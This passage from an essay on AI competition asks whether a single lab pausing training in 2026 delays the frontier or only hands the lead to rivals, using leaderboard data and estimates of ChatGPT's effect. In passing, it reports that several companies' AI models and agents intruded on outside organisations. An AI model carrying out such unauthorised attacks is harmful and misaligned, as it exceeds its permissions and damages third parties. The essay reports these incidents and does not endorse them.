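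OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress even though the information was commercially sensitive, which would help rivals see how fast it was moving. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

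OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with a proposal for the whole industry and didn't announce a matching delay. Its not doing so is weak evidence about whether it would match a longer delay, since it had already paused twice that year and may have felt it had done its share. Anthropic's delay runs until at least January, so it is too early to know whether rivals will use it to get ahead.

Meta was less enthusiastic. In August, PYMNTS ran an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and Altman wanted, but said Meta had itself delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

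The governments that could enforce a slowdown were no more eager for one. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The White House later backed a voluntary accord that recommends something like embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down.

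Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would burden competitors. UA.News reports that a draft bill the company had been promoting leaked in October, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, partly over whether federal rules would override state ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. If the critics are right, Anthropic's delay is less surprising, since a company asking for strict rules has a reason to show that it can operate under them.

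### Whether the pauses refute the view that nobody can stop alone

In Davos in January, Minton Beddoes suggested that Amodei could just slow down, and he replied that the companies couldn't. By the end of November, his own company had chosen to slow down without an agreement with its American rivals or China. Competition therefore does not make it impossible for one company to slow down.

These pauses don't contradict Karnofsky's version of the claim, because he was worried about a halt lasting years. They lasted between 11 days and six weeks, or a little more if Anthropic extends its delay. They were also partial, since OpenAI kept selling its models and releasing smaller ones, and Anthropic is continuing its research on a smaller scale. A company can evidently interrupt an important part of its work for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, but nobody has tested a six-month pause.

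The incidents also made most of the pauses easier to justify. Once a company's models have attacked outsiders, it risks lawsuits and new attacks if it carries on as before. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. By mid-August, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, so a company that ignored the problem might have upset its own staff. Pausing after such incidents is responsible, but the company gives up little that it could safely have kept. A company that paused over a danger nobody had yet seen would have much less support.

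KTVU lists intrusions by models from Google and Meta as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made it harder for any of these companies to dismiss a competitor's pause as hysteria. Anthropic's summer halt may also have overlapped with OpenAI's, in which case each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. The pauses were still unilateral, since the companies hadn't coordinated them, but conditions were unusually favourable for pausing.

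Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against the view, because no new incident forced it and OpenAI had just released a stronger model. However, the delay came after months of incidents across the industry, when Anthropic had more money than ever. None of the pauses is known to have ended because a rival moved, but OpenAI's pauses were so short that rivals had little time to put pressure on the company. Anthropic may face a harder decision in January if its safety work is behind schedule and a competitor has moved ahead.

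## Whether one company's restraint delays progress or only changes who leads

When an AI company holds back, the public may wait longer for a new ability, the whole industry may take longer to build it, or a rival may take the lead. These effects don't always occur together. Most people waited about seven months for GPT-4 after OpenAI finished training it, because no rival had a model as good. But OpenAI could already use it in its own work, so the wait delayed the technology's development less than it delayed public access.

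### The most that one company can delay the frontier

Suppose the leading company stops for a time T, and its closest rival is a time g behind. Without the stop, the leader would reach some new level of capability on a certain date, and the rival would reach it g later. With the stop, the leader gets there T late, while the rival keeps to its own schedule. The frontier reaches that level when the first company does, so

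delay to the frontier ≤ the smaller of T and g.

If T is shorter than g, the leader stays ahead by g − T. If T is longer, the rival ends up ahead by T − g.

| How far behind the closest rival is | Leader stops for 6 weeks | Leader stops for 6 months (26 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 6-week delay; leader still 1 week ahead | 7-week delay; rival 19 weeks ahead |
| 13 weeks | 6-week delay; leader still 7 weeks ahead | 13-week delay; rival 13 weeks ahead |
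| 30 weeks | 6-week delay; leader still 24 weeks ahead | 26-week delay; leader still 4 weeks ahead |

If a rival is seven weeks behind, a leader that stops for six months delays the frontier by only seven weeks, one week more than if it had stopped for six weeks, and it ends up far behind. A leader that stops for six weeks and then stops again can add only one more week of delay, unless it has rebuilt its lead in the meantime. A company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the frontier at all by stopping, at least on this simple account.

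The 30-week row shows roughly what would happen if all the American companies stopped together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But the gap varied from four to 14 months. If it were four months, a joint American stop of six months would delay the frontier by four months and leave a Chinese company two months ahead.

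### How far behind the closest rival is

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI reports that 17 models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. OpenAI could probably have paused for six months in 2023 and kept its lead, but it would have much less room to do so now.

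But a model's time at the top is only a rough stand-in for g. Epoch counts models and not companies, so when a company overtakes itself, its older model loses the top spot even though no rival has caught up. The release dates and scores in Epoch's data show how much difference this can make:

| Leading model | Days at the top | First model from another company to pass its score | Days until then |
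|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

In these cases, rivals needed three to 15 weeks. GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 had come within 0.3 points of it after 47 days. Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable guess at g, though perhaps a little low.

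Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the gains from one leader to the next have also become smaller. Models may therefore lose the top spot sooner partly because companies release small improvements more often. Epoch's dates are release dates, and a rival may have had an equally good unreleased model for months, or the leader may have had a better one. Epoch's data list an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic was keeping from most customers, but give it no score.

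Even with perfect scores, it would be hard to express a gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have the same score. Comparing a trailing model with the leader just above its score gives a different gap than comparing it with the one just below. For example, Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro, released 182 days earlier, and higher than GPT-5 Pro, released 224 days earlier. The two gaps differ by six weeks, which is as long as Anthropic's announced delay. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines.

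The lead was still changing in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores, also ranked Fable 5.2 first that month. Anthropic therefore seems to have been at or near the front when it announced its training delay. But the delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. If OpenAI or Google was going to finish a better model first anyway, Anthropic's six-week delay may not slow the frontier at all.

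For dangerous abilities, the lag of open-weight models may matter more than the gap between the leading companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. A company that restricts a model because criminals might misuse it can therefore expect a downloadable model of similar general ability about four months later. That model might be worse at hacking, since Epoch's index measures general ability, but the restriction probably gives defenders months rather than years to prepare.

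### What the bound leaves out

The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what the leader does. But a rival learns from the leader's products and papers, so it may slow down if the leader stops releasing them. Suppose a rival is seven weeks behind and works at half its usual speed while the leader is stopped. After 26 weeks it has made 13 weeks' progress and is six weeks past the point where the leader stopped. Without the stop, the leader would have been 26 weeks past that point, so the frontier is 20 weeks late, well over the calculation's seven-week maximum.

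A fall to half speed is only an illustration, and probably too large now that several companies can learn from one another. A company that stops training but keeps selling its best model gives rivals just as much to copy as before. Similarly, Google's wait before ChatGPT did little to slow rivals because it kept publishing its research.

Other effects can shorten the delay. Staff may leave a company that has stopped and take their ideas to a rival, or start their own company, as Shazeer and De Freitas did. A rival may speed up if it sees a chance to get ahead. The company that stopped may also make up some of the lost time, as Amodei expects Anthropic to do. If Anthropic made up four of its six lost weeks by the summer, its later models would be delayed by only two weeks.

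### How much ChatGPT sped up AI

A launch can also attract money and new competitors to the whole field, so a company that holds back might delay progress at the frontier by longer than its own lead over competitors. Most of the debate about this has concerned ChatGPT.

The best-known estimates come from an online argument in early 2023. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the technique hadn't done much to speed up AI. RLHF trains models using people's ratings, and OpenAI had used it to make ChatGPT. One commenter disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

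Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because people hadn't realised how good language models already were, and they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it made more sense to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

The two were using different totals. The commenter guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of only 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if it lasted only one year. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, but he admitted he hadn't thought about it much.

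The commenter put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. One reason was that investors attracted by ChatGPT would probably fund work aimed directly at AGI, which might make their money three to five times as important as other AI investment. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Another participant thought the investment totals were inflated. They calculated that $50 billion would let one big technology company hire about 55,000 people, when such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. If the total were smaller, $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

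These figures are all estimates rather than measurements. Christiano was defending his own research, and the commenter had spent two years warning people that RLHF would help companies sell AI. The number of users has a better basis. The bank UBS used web traffic data to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The commenter then raised the estimate of its impact by half, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

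The commenter worried even more about new competitors than about lost weeks, because they thought governments would find it harder to regulate AI once Google and Microsoft were both committed to it. Someone replied that big companies often welcome rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public want regulation. So an early launch could speed up the race and also make people more willing to restrain it.

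### Whether more rivals could slow the field

Some people think an extra competitor slows AI down. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defence of the Claude 3 launch, argues that investors would pay most for a monopoly. If OpenAI clearly had the best model, it could charge high prices, and investors might give it X billion dollars. If Anthropic had an equally good model, investors wouldn't know which company would win and would expect lower profits from both, so each might get only a third of X.

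Suppose OpenAI would have $30 billion to spend without Anthropic as a rival, but only $10 billion with it, and the two companies together would have $20 billion. Since a frontier training run is one very large expense, dividing the money could slow progress at the frontier even more than reducing the total would. But these figures are made up, and no data supports the argument. A close rival can also make investors more generous, because each company needs more money to stay ahead. Competition with OpenAI clearly didn't leave Anthropic short of funds.

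The one relevant measurement doesn't settle the question. The best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was soon after Claude 3 ended GPT-4's long lead, so progress sped up just when, on this argument, it should have slowed down. It was also about 17 months after ChatGPT, long enough for new investors' money to have paid for chips and training. But Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Those techniques could have sped up progress however many companies were competing.

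### If Google or Anthropic had released a chatbot first

If Lemoine's account is right, Google could have released a version of LaMDA in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. It is far from certain that this would have started the boom early. Character released its chatbots in 2022 without causing a panic at Google. A Google chatbot would have attracted more attention, but it might have disappointed users. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* reports that executives were also worried about taking visitors away from websites, and wanted AI answers in search to include links to their sources, so an early version might have been quite limited. If it had embarrassed Google, other companies might have become more cautious for a while.

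Google's wait probably did little to delay better models, because its researchers kept working and publishing. An earlier launch might have persuaded its leaders to invest much more in language models, as the code red later did. It might also have kept Shazeer and De Freitas at the company, leaving one fewer competitor. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

Anthropic's case better fits the view that a company's restraint can delay progress by no more than its lead over competitors. Anthropic held Claude back for longer than its lead over OpenAI, so the public got a good chatbot when OpenAI released one, and OpenAI became the best-known company in the field. The delay may have been even shorter than Anthropic's lead, since rumours about its project reportedly made OpenAI hurry.

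Anthropic had already trained Claude and was using it for research, so delaying its release could slow the frontier mainly by postponing the AI boom. Christiano thought GPT-4 would have had much the same effect on people's perceptions as ChatGPT, and he guessed that releasing ChatGPT three and a half months earlier brought AGI one to four weeks closer. If the effect is proportional to the head start, then as a very rough estimate, releasing Claude five months before ChatGPT might have brought AGI a further one and a half to six weeks closer.

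That is a guess based on another guess. It also assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, which is doubtful because Anthropic was a small company that few people had heard of. If the commenter's figures are right, the wait gained several months. Anthropic could still compete after waiting, and by November 2026 it was back at or near the front of the field.
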